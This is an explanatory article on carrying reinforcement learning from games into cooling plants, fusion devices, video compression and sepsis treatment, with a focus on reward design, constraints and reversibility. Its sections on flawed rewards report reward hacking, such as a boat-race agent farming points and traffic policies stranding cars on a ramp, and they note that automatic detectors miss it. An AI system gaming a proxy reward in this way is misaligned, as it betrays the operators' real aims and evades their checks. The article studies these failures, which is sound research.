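# Reusing one learning method across domains: which safety assumptions do not carry over from games to industry, medicine and finance

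## What is reused and what is written anew for each domain

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, adjusting itself to get higher numerical scores for its results. Researchers developed much of the method's modern form on games, from Atari to Go and Dota 2, because games have built-in scores and a computer can play them millions of times. Engineers have since applied it to cooling plants, fusion devices, intensive care and trading. They reuse the learning method almost unchanged, but each new team has to specify what to reward, what to measure, which limits to respect and when a simpler controller should take over. Much of the finished system's safety depends on these specifications.

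### The control problem

A controller runs a loop in which it reads measurements, picks an action, and lets the system respond. A thermostat does this with one measurement and two actions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran the loop every five minutes at two large facilities, using 50 measurements to choose 12 settings.

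The standard model of such a loop is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s, a, s')$, the number that the learner tries to maximize over time;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

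"Markov" refers to a condition on the state: it must contain everything about the past that bears on what happens next. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it does. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big]$$

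Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0.

For example, a controller runs a hot-water tank that feeds a workshop. Each hour the tank is either warm or cold, and the controller either heats it or waits. Heating costs 2 and ensures the tank is warm the next hour. If the controller waits, a warm tank has an even chance of going cold, and a cold one stays cold. Each hour with a cold tank costs the workshop 5. The reward is minus the hour's total cost, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

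Two policies both start with a warm tank. One heats every hour for a reward of $-2$ each time, so its discounted sum is $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$. The other heats only when the tank is cold. If $W$ and $C$ are its expected discounted sums from a warm and a cold start, then $W = 0.9(0.5W + 0.5C)$ and $C = -7 + 0.9W$, which gives $W \approx -21.7$. Constant heating therefore has the higher expected sum, even though waiting always gives a higher reward in the current hour.

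If the penalty for a cold hour is 4 instead of 5, the waiting policy's sum becomes about −18.6, and waiting is the best policy. Waiting is also best if the penalty stays at 5 and $\gamma$ drops to 0.5, with a sum of −2.8 against −4. A learning algorithm could find the best policy in all three cases with the same code, but only a person who knows the workshop can tell which case describes it.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay on the risks of deploying reinforcement learning, describes it as a general, data-driven optimizer. A general optimizer is a learning or search method that improves whatever measure its users supply, in any domain that provides the required inputs. Its counterpart, the safety specification, is everything engineers write for one site to keep a controller safe, including reward terms, limits, forbidden actions, fallback rules and release tests.

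### Moving the algorithm, moving the policy

MuZero shows how little of a domain an algorithm needs to contain. DeepMind built it to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it no model of how any of them works. One network turns observations into an internal state. A second predicts what a candidate action would do to that state and what immediate reward it would bring. A third predicts a sensible policy and the value of the position, meaning the expected sum of future rewards. The program uses these predictions to search through imagined sequences of actions, makes its move, and then adjusts all three networks to reduce this error:

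$$\text{error} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\, E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $k$ counts the steps the program looks ahead, and each $E$ measures how far a prediction for that step was from the results of actual play and the search. The last term keeps the networks' weights $\theta$ small. No term is specific to board games or video games. The designers' goals enter the formula through the rewards and through the value, which adds up the rewards.

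Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) also assumes little about the domain. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then reweights the current policy's actions by $\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the better actions are favoured, and fits a network to the reweighted actions. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) ran it on simulated control problems, up to a humanoid body with 56 degrees of freedom, and used the same optimisation settings throughout except for the number of samples collected between updates.

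An algorithm can be reused in a second domain, but a trained policy usually cannot, because its network's inputs and outputs would not fit. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 player with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that shifts a policy toward actions that turned out better than expected while limiting how much the policy changes in one update. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that took in about 16,000 values per step and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of PPO on a factory heating network, where the controller chooses one of three settings for each of four pieces of equipment. That makes 81 possible combinations, none of which corresponds to an action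 in Dota 2. Even within games, DeepMind trained MuZero separately for chess and for Go.

The Dota project also provides a rare case of a trained policy being reused in a changed environment. Over ten months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the team kept changing the observations and the network. Training from scratch after each change would have taken too many resources. The team instead developed "surgery", a set of tools for building a new network that gives the same action probabilities as the old one for every observation, exactly where possible and approximately elsewhere. Training then continued with the new network. The team performed more than twenty surgeries and switched to a new version of the game eight days before beating the world champions. This worked because each new environment was an amended version of the same game, so most of what the old network had learned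 still applied.

Four transfers between domains, or between neighbouring uses, are well documented. In each, a team kept the core of the algorithm and trained a new policy. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues closely followed the original MuZero training set-up in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022). Degrave, Felici and colleagues used MPO on the TCV, a Swiss tokamak (a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Luo and colleagues used value learning, which predicts the long-run result of each candidate action and picks the best.

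| Method | Earlier use | Later use | Reward in the later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Board games and Atari (Schrittwieser and colleagues) | Video compression (Mandhane and colleagues) | Win or loss against its own past results on the same video |
| PPO | Dota 2 (Berner and colleagues) | Factory heating network (Lademann and colleagues) | Minus operating costs and weighted penalties |
| MPO | Simulated control benchmarks (Abdolmaleki and colleagues) | Fusion device (Degrave and colleagues) | Closeness to target values such as plasma shape and current |
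| Value learning | Cooling of Google's data centres | Cooling of commercial buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Minus the energy used in each five-minute step |

The fusion policy did transfer from a simulator of the TCV to the real TCV, but the simulator modelled that same machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how another group applied the approach to DIII-D, a different tokamak, and trained in a simulator again.

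The difference matters for safety because test results apply to a particular policy in a particular environment. OpenAI's Dota player won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games. This is strong evidence that the network plays Dota well, and some evidence that PPO can find good policies for long, complicated problems. It is no evidence that a heating policy trained with PPO will keep the water warm. An engineer who cites PPO's record to support a new controller shows only that PPO optimizes well, and a strong optimizer given a badly written reward is more effective at producing the wrong result.

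### What a game supplies

Games tend to satisfy four assumptions that players and programmers rarely need to state: the score is the actual goal, the observation contains enough information to choose an action, the game can be restarted without consequences, and the simulator is the same environment in which the agent will be used.

In chess, only the result counts under the rules, so MuZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But some game scores are poor measures of success. Interconnects recounts a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for tricks, in which a learning program ran up a high score without taking part in the race. OpenAI did not train its Dota player on victory alone. Berner and colleagues used the team's knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources, and they found these extra rewards important for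 successful training. They still had an easy and undisputed check on the hand-made reward, because they could play a match and see who won.

The second assumption fails in games more often than people tend to suppose. A Go player can see the whole board, but a poker player cannot see the other hands, and StarCraft and Dota hide whatever is out of sight of a player's own units. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address imperfect-information games such as poker. A single Atari frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so programs commonly take in several frames at once. When the measurements do not determine the true state, the problem is called partially observable. Games of this kind are good evidence that learning can cope with partial observability. The Dota network, which had a memory, beat the best human team. However, a game's programmers know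 exactly what they have hidden and can look it up afterwards, while nobody has such a record for the inside of a patient.

A game can be reset after a loss without harm, so a program can practise on a very large scale. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames of play, or about 5 billion decisions, since the program picked an action every fourth frame. An industrial plant that takes one decision every five minutes would need more than 47,000 years to supply as many, and it would have to keep working throughout. Reversibility, meaning whether operators can return a system to an earlier state at acceptable cost, is not an issue in chess because the board can always be reset.

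A chess program's simulator is the game itself, so training conditions match those of use exactly. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that search-based planning had its great successes where a perfect simulator existed, while the dynamics of real problems are often complex and unknown. Much of digital life also allows a simulator that matches reality, a condition the Interconnects essay writes as "sim=real". Video compression largely meets it too, because the program can train on the same encoder it will later control. That probably helps explain why video compression was MuZero's first use outside games. But videos keep changing, and a controller that did well on last year's uploads may encounter videos unlike those it trained on.

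### The nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, drew up the first systematic list of what stands between such methods and real systems. (Hester and Stone had earlier listed four challenges for robots, and the later list includes all four.) The three researchers, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, did not sort their nine challenges by the assumptions of games, but most of them sort easily:

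| Challenge | What it looks like on site | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning offline, from fixed logs | The old controller's records are the only data at the start | A reset is free |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | One plant, sometimes with an hour or more between decisions | A reset is free |
| Large, continuous state and action spaces | Many sensors and actuators at once | None of the four |
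| Safety constraints | Limits on temperature, contact force or battery charge | The score is the aim; a reset is free |
| Partial observability and change over time | Unseen wear in motors, buildup in pipes | The observation suffices; the simulator is the environment |
| Unspecified or multiple objectives | Energy use against speed | The score is the aim |
| Explainability | Operators need to trace the origin of an error | The score is the aim |
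| Real-time inference | A deadline of milliseconds or minutes for each action | The simulator is the environment |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | A recommendation that takes weeks to show its effect | The observation suffices |

Some of these placements are debatable. A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect even when doing so reduces its reward, so it covers part of the aim that the score leaves out. Using one also presupposes that some damage is hard to undo. Explainability belongs with the score because operators ask for reasons when they doubt that a good score means good control, whereas nobody needs a chess program's reasons to agree that it won. Real-time inference fits least well. A simulator can run faster than real time to produce data, or pause while the program computes, but a real plant can do neither. High dimensionality breaks none of the assumptions,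 since Dota is also high-dimensional.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat the lack of a good simulator as the background to everything on the list, not as an item of its own. Many systems are too complex to model, or too varied for anyone to model each instance, so all exploration has to happen on the real system.

They also proposed a measurement for most of the challenges, and these show much of what researchers could ignore in games. Research papers commonly report the average return per episode. For a real system, the three researchers proposed counting violations of each safety constraint separately, reporting each component of the reward separately, and looking at the worst cases as well as the mean. A factory controller has to work on every robot, and a high average return can hide the fact that it keeps breaking one of them.

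An extended version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), tested the listed challenges experimentally. The team ran two leading algorithms, one of them a variant of MPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid walk. It then added the challenges in controlled amounts. Performance fell as the team delayed observations or actions by up to 20 time steps. Delaying rewards did less harm, with no marked drop until about 100 steps, except on harder tasks such as the humanoid. Adding meaningless dimensions to the input left final performance intact on three of the four tasks, which fits the idea that size alone does not separate games from industrial plants. But when the team combined several challenges, both algorithms failed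 quickly, even at mild settings.

This is about as close as the literature comes to a controlled test. The team removed the convenient assumptions but kept the same algorithms and simulated bodies, and performance fell. Some of the loss may reflect poor tuning, because the team had chosen the algorithms' settings for the undisturbed tasks. But a team that reuses an existing algorithm also inherits settings chosen elsewhere.

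### Is a new domain cheap?

People disagree about how much work the next domain will take. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) expresses the hope that a single algorithm could optimise thousands of real-world systems. Degrave and colleagues write that their design could be "rapidly deployed on a new tokamak", without the system of separate controllers that such machines now need. Optimists can also fairly argue that conventional controllers need local design too, often a lot of it. Tokamak engineers must do substantial new work whenever physicists want a different plasma shape, whereas the learned approach produced several shapes with only minor adjustments to the reward.

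David Silver, who helped to create MuZero, gave a further reason in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*: in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works", and MuZero can do without one. That is true, but a learned model can stand in for only one of the five parts of a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities. People still have to decide which measurements make up the state, which actions the controller may take, and how large the penalty should be for an hour when the workshop is cold.

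People who have adapted a method to a new domain tend to stress how much work it takes. Luo and colleagues used an algorithm similar to the one that had cooled Google's data centres, so theirs was the smallest change of domain of the four, yet they still credit their fixes to the considerable time they spent learning the domain, partly from cooling experts. Lademann and colleagues note that the work may continue after launch. Equipment ages, owners add components and tariffs change, and each change may require a revised simulator, a retrained policy and a new search for good settings. DeepMind acknowledged that its video project meant "solving a whole new set of problems". A year later, Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported that AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had cut the proportion of underused data-centre hardware by up to 19 percent in trials, but said "We're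 not there yet" about general-purpose tools for computing as a whole.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the work of adding a task at an existing site with the work of setting up the first task at a new one. The fusion results suggest that adding a task can take little work once a team has built the simulator, the sensor models and the limits for that site. The claim of rapid deployment was a forecast when applied to the first task at a new site. Engineering hours would be the best measure of the work, but papers of this kind seldom report them, so a list of what each team had to build must serve instead. On the TCV, that list included an accurate simulator, models of the particular sensors and power supplies, realistic variation in operating conditions, and a way to run the network within 50 microseconds.

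Every such list includes the reward, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider formulating it a large part of the work of deployment. In their experience, the owners of a system often don't have a clear idea of what they want to optimize. They name one metric, the team trains a policy on it, and everyone discovers only afterward that the old controller had also been keeping other metrics at acceptable levels.

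## Turning an operator's aims into a reward

The rules of chess define the reward, but a heating plant has no such rules. Its owner wants low fuel bills and steady temperatures, which conflict because holding a temperature steady usually takes more fuel. Fuel has a price, but an hour of discomfort in a workshop does not. In medicine, a patient's kidney function has no price either.

Results may also arrive too late to guide the decisions that produced them. In intensive care, doctors adjust drugs every few hours and may not learn for weeks whether the patient will survive. A designer can reward survival alone, as in the AI Clinician, an early system for treating sepsis. But then the learner gets one number for a long series of decisions, with no indication of which ones mattered. Many designers therefore add earlier measurements, such as blood pressure, and hope that they correlate with survival.

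### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine several aims is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. Suppose a heating plant can run one of two schedules. Schedule A costs 8 and misses the target temperature by 1 degree. Schedule B costs 7 and misses it by 3 degrees. The designer writes:

$$\text{reward} = -\text{cost} - w \times \text{deviation}$$

A earns $-8 - w$ and B earns $-7 - 3w$, so A earns more only if $w$ exceeds 0.5. The weight $w$ sets how many units of cost one degree counts for. If the plant heats offices, 0.3 may be reasonable. If it heats a water tank in which dangerous bacteria can grow at lower temperatures, a designer who picks 0.3 has accepted a health risk to save one unit of cost. Choosing the weight is then a safety decision, even though it looks like one more setting to tune in the code. The training results will not show that the value was wrong.

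Some sensible compromises never win under a weighted sum. Schedule C costs 7.6 and misses by 2 degrees. It beats A only if $w$ is below 0.4 and beats B only if $w$ is above 0.6, so no weight selects it. Yet C is the cheapest schedule for an owner who can tolerate a miss of at most 2 degrees. If the designer squares the deviation, C wins, but only for weights between 0.12 and about 0.133. A designer who tried 0.1 and then 0.2 would go from B to A without finding C.

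### Video compression: turning a limit back into a contest

MuZero's transfer to video compression shows one way to avoid choosing a weight. A video encoder picks a compression level for each frame, a whole number from 0 to 255, with lower numbers keeping more detail but using more bits. The user sets a target bitrate, which in effect limits the video's size, and the encoder should deliver the best picture within that limit. Mandhane and colleagues trained MuZero to choose the levels for VP9, a widely used video format, in place of the standard encoder's hand-written rules.

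Compressing a video within a bit budget requires planning because bits used on early frames are not available for later ones. In one test clip, the scene changed near the very end. The standard encoder had used up its budget by then and encoded the last frames at poor quality. MuZero had saved some bits during the first 140 frames and could use them for the new scene.

If the reward is picture quality minus a weight times any excess over the limit, no single weight suits every video and every target, because a clip of someone talking fits within its limit easily and a sports clip barely fits. The team tried adjusting the weight during training, but this was hard to tune. The best version they obtained needed about three and a half times as many bits as the standard encoder for the same quality.

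What worked was a contest between the program and its own past results, which the team called self-competition. For each pairing of a training video with a target size, the software kept a running average of past quality, $\bar{P}$, and of past overshoot, $\bar{O}$, the amount by which the result exceeded the target. It then scored each new attempt, with quality $P$ and overshoot $O$, as follows:

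$$\text{return} = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sgn}(P - \bar{P}) & \text{if } O \le 0 \text{ and } \bar{O} \le 0 \\ -\operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(\bar{O},0)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the new attempt or the average is over the limit, the attempt wins if its excess is smaller. If both are within the limit, the one with the better picture quality wins. Because the limit takes priority, nobody has to decide how much picture quality an extra bit is worth. The averages also improve as the program does, so the program keeps competing against an opponent at about its own level.

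In tests on 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero needed 4.72 percent fewer bits on average than the standard encoder for the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for smaller files saved 6.28 percent. This reward required the team to reintroduce a weight, which they set to 0.005 based on the average trade-off between size and quality in the training videos. DeepMind then reported an average saving of 4 percent on part of YouTube's live traffic. Google DeepMind later extended the method to decisions about how the encoder groups frames, which saved more.

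The saving depends on the measure of quality. The team trained on PSNR, which is based on the error in each pixel. By VMAF, which is meant to reflect how viewers perceive the picture, the better variant saved only 1.88 percent. Self-competition had removed most of the need for a weight, but the reward still used PSNR as a stand-in for what viewers like.

The limit also remained soft. MuZero exceeded the target on 20 percent of the test videos, against 64 percent for the standard encoder, and exceeded it by more than 5 percent on about 2 percent of the videos. A small excess is acceptable for video, but it would be unacceptable for a boiler controller to exceed its pressure limit on a fifth of its runs.

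Self-competition would also be hard to copy in a hospital because doctors cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The program has to encode the same video to the same target several times before its record is useful. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a neural network might learn to predict the record for unseen videos. A hospital could try the same with patients, but any error in the prediction would become an error in the reward.

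### What flawed rewards do

Most operators cannot turn their task into a contest, so designers reward something measurable and hope it tracks the operator's aim. Researchers call this a proxy reward. They call it reward hacking when a learner does well by the proxy but badly by the real aim, as in the boat race where a program collected points without racing.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards to study their effects. They used a traffic simulator, a model of COVID-19 spreading through a population, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others replaced an aim with a different measure, such as using average speed instead of commuting time, and one covered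 traffic only near a merge. The team trained each policy on a proxy and scored it by the true reward. They repeated this with networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell, and in four of those five it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size. In one of those four, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

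A team that tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally, with no sign of what a larger network would do. Checking that the proxy correlates with the true aim would not have helped much either, because in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two had a strong positive correlation even where the policy was hacking its reward. They also built automatic detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

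These results do not show how often real projects go wrong, since the team chose the flaws. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. In one of the Atari cases the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so picked up more points as well. (In the other Atari case, longer training did eventually reduce the true reward.)

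In the diabetes task, whether a policy counts as a success depends on whose aims define the true reward. Pan and colleagues made the patient's health the proxy and the cost of treatment the true reward, because a poorer patient may have to choose the cheapest plan. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more, so it counted as a failure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also simulated insulin treatment, but they made health the true reward and used a proxy that put cost first. Under their true reward, a policy that protects the patient at extra expense is a success.

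Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why reasonable proxies fail. Designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, and among human drivers higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. Optimization then pushes the system into situations that human drivers almost never create, such as cars parked indefinitely on a ramp, and there the relationship breaks down. The three researchers therefore penalize a new policy for moving away from the situations that an existing one, the base policy, normally encounters:

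$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

$J(\pi,\tilde{R})$ is the policy's expected discounted proxy reward. The term $\mu$ describes how often a policy meets each combination of state and action, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's frequencies depart from the base policy's. The weaker the correlation between proxy and true reward, the larger $\lambda$ has to be. Comparing only the actions is not enough, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the old one but can, over time, take blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

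The table gives the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in three of their tasks, where a number closer to zero is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

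In traffic and blood glucose, the penalty achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved about a ninth, perhaps because good policies there are quite unlike the base policy. These figures are for the best setting of $\lambda$ in each task, and finding that setting requires a true reward to compare against, which a real site does not have. More recent work such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses the traffic and epidemic tasks, so much of the evidence about remedies comes from the same few simulators.

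### Seven rewards for the same patients

In the simulators, researchers could write down a true reward and check the policies against it. This is not possible with the hospital records used in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023). Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Yu and Huang used the records of 14,012 intensive-care patients to train policies that chose among five levels of each treatment every hour. They kept the patients and the learning method the same and varied what the reward measured.

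The rewards were based on three pairs of measurements. The first pair was two versions of a standard organ-failure score. The second was blood pressure and lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock. The third was blood oxygen pressure and clotting time, which a separate model had identified as most closely associated with death.

| Reward measures changes in | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
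| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ-failure scores, oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| All of these | 12.2% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| *Doctors' actual treatment* | *14.5%* |

A doctor could defend any of these rewards, yet the estimates differ by 5.9 percentage points, nearly twice the 3.2-point improvement that the best policy seems to offer over the doctors. A measurement is also hard to judge on its own. Blood pressure and lactate make the worst reward by themselves but the best one when combined with oxygen and clotting time. Adding the organ-failure scores to that combination makes the reward worse.

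These percentages are estimates from records, and no patient received the treatments. Yu and Huang first worked out how death rates in the records varied with the expected return. They then estimated each policy's return from what doctors had done, and used that relationship to estimate the policy's mortality. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced.

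In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that standard off-policy evaluation is unsuitable for comparing rewards. It measures a policy's value under one fixed reward, so the values of policies with different rewards are not on the same scale. Part of the spread from 11.3 to 17.2 percent may therefore come from the measurement rather than the treatments, and the 11.3 percent is weak evidence that the best policy would save lives. The choice of reward is still just as important, because a hospital would rely on the same kind of estimate when choosing.

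### Learning the reward from people

People who cannot put a price on a degree or a day in intensive care can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Designers can collect such comparisons and fit a reward to them. The usual model assumes that if two courses of events have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

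The software adjusts the reward until the reward predicts the recorded choices well, and a learner then trains on it. Language model developers widely use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward learned this way is still a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models it as a mixture, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an output is and $s$ is some feature that people happened to favour but that does not matter in use. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, an output with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ scores 0.72, while one with $q = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.76. The less acceptable output scores higher, even though acceptability has 80 percent of the weight. A system that searches harder for high scores will find more such outputs.

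A designer can also start with a hand-written reward and use preferences only to correct it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the flawed reward, then ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. They use these comparisons to learn a correction, which they add to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, their method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour and leave the other score unchanged, on the theory that most flawed rewards score some behaviour too highly. They tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators and on a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons they allowed, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

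A program generated the answers in these tests from the true reward, with some randomness. This is common practice and keeps the experiments affordable, but it assumes that the people answering have a consistent aim, which the owners of real systems often lack. The diabetes result also shows that a repaired reward can still be flawed, since performance eventually got worse when the team trained on it for longer.

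Tan and colleagues looked for preferences in the summaries that doctors had already written when patients left hospital. A language model graded each stay from 1 to 5 based on its summary, and the team fitted a reward that favoured the better-graded stays. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. The team then used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays to compare the new reward with three hand-written ones, including one for survival alone. They used the same learning algorithm for all four.

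To avoid the problem of scale, they checked whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions happened to resemble a policy's advice. The new reward did about as well as the survival reward on deaths and better on recovery. Patients whose treatment was closer to the new reward's policy had more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner. The pattern also held, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

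Tan and colleagues state that these are associations, not causal effects. The associations could mislead because a patient who deteriorates receives more drugs, which moves the treatment further from any policy that favours lighter doses, even if following that policy would have done harm. The team adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards.

Using summaries still required the team to make value judgements. Their grading instructions rank every survivor, including those discharged to hospice care, above every patient who died. A sudden and possibly preventable death gets a 1, and a prolonged, expected one gets a 2. The training formula also treats the step from 2 to 3, from death to survival in very poor condition, as equal to the step from 4 to 5, from partial to good recovery. Many doctors might accept these judgements, but some patients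 would not. The judgements also act as weights, and they are easier to overlook in a page of instructions than an explicit weight $w$ is in a formula.

### Limits instead of penalties

Sometimes the owner wants a fixed limit instead of a trade-off. If the heating plant must never miss its target by more than 2 degrees, the designer can state that as a constraint and ask for the cheapest schedule that satisfies it. That schedule is C, which the designer could not select with any weight on the plain deviation. The owner can give the limit in degrees, and an inspector can check it against the temperature log without knowing the reward.

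Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. They are partly right, because someone still has to choose the 2 degrees, and a limit covers only what someone thought to list. In the traffic task, a limit on collisions would not have freed the cars stuck on the ramp, though a limit on waiting time would have. But a designer who saw the need to limit waiting time would probably also have noticed what was wrong with rewarding average speed.

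Still, setting limits instead of penalties can help when the people who know the system already think in limits. A boiler engineer can state a maximum pressure far more easily than the right penalty for each unit above it. In video compression, the user supplied the limit with each video, so Mandhane and colleagues could build their contest around it.

Limits can also be impossible to meet together. On a very cold day, perhaps no schedule keeps the workshop within 2 degrees without running the boiler above its rated temperature. The video team had only one limit, so when it had to be broken, their rule could simply prefer the smaller excess. A plant with several limits needs someone to decide in advance which to break first, and that person still has to compare a cold workshop with a damaged boiler.

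## Trial and error where mistakes cannot be undone

A limit on boiler pressure protects the boiler only if the controller can predict which actions would exceed it, and a reinforcement learner usually learns what an action does by trying it. Exploration means taking actions with uncertain results instead of the one that looks best so far. Without it, the controller of the hot-water tank might heat every hour and never collect data on how fast a warm tank cools, so it could not learn that waiting is sometimes cheaper. A common way to explore is to take a random action in a small share of steps.

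Exploration in a game is harmless, even when the game has moves that a player cannot undo. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that trained on Sokoban for a billion steps. The standard agents in that study still solved fewer than 60 percent of the levels, but an agent that made a level unsolvable lost only the rest of that attempt, because software generated a new level for each one.

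### Degrees of reversibility

Suppose a controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The action is reversible if some policy $\pi$ can bring the system back to $s$ with high probability, in bounded time and at bounded cost:

$$P_\pi(T \le K \ \text{ and } \ C \le c \mid s, a) \;\ge\; \delta \quad \text{for some policy } \pi$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the return takes and $C$ is its cost. The people responsible for the site choose the limits $K$ and $c$ and the required probability $\delta$. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition without the cost. It defines an action's degree of reversibility within $K$ steps as the highest probability of return that any policy can achieve in that time. Leaving out the cost makes sense in a game, where moves are free. At a plant, cost often determines whether an action counts as reversible, because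 an operator with enough money can replace almost anything that burns out.

| Action | Way back | Cost of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding a tile in a sliding puzzle | Slide it back | One move |
| Raising a thermostat by two degrees | Lower it and wait | Some fuel, perhaps an hour |
| Pushing a Sokoban box against a wall | A long detour, or none | At least 17 moves in one example; elsewhere, the level |
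| Submitting a form on a live website | Ask the recipient to discard it | Depends on the recipient |
| Letting servers overheat | Replace the damaged ones | Money and lost service |
| Giving too much of a drug | Stop, and treat the effects | Possible lasting harm; no return from death |

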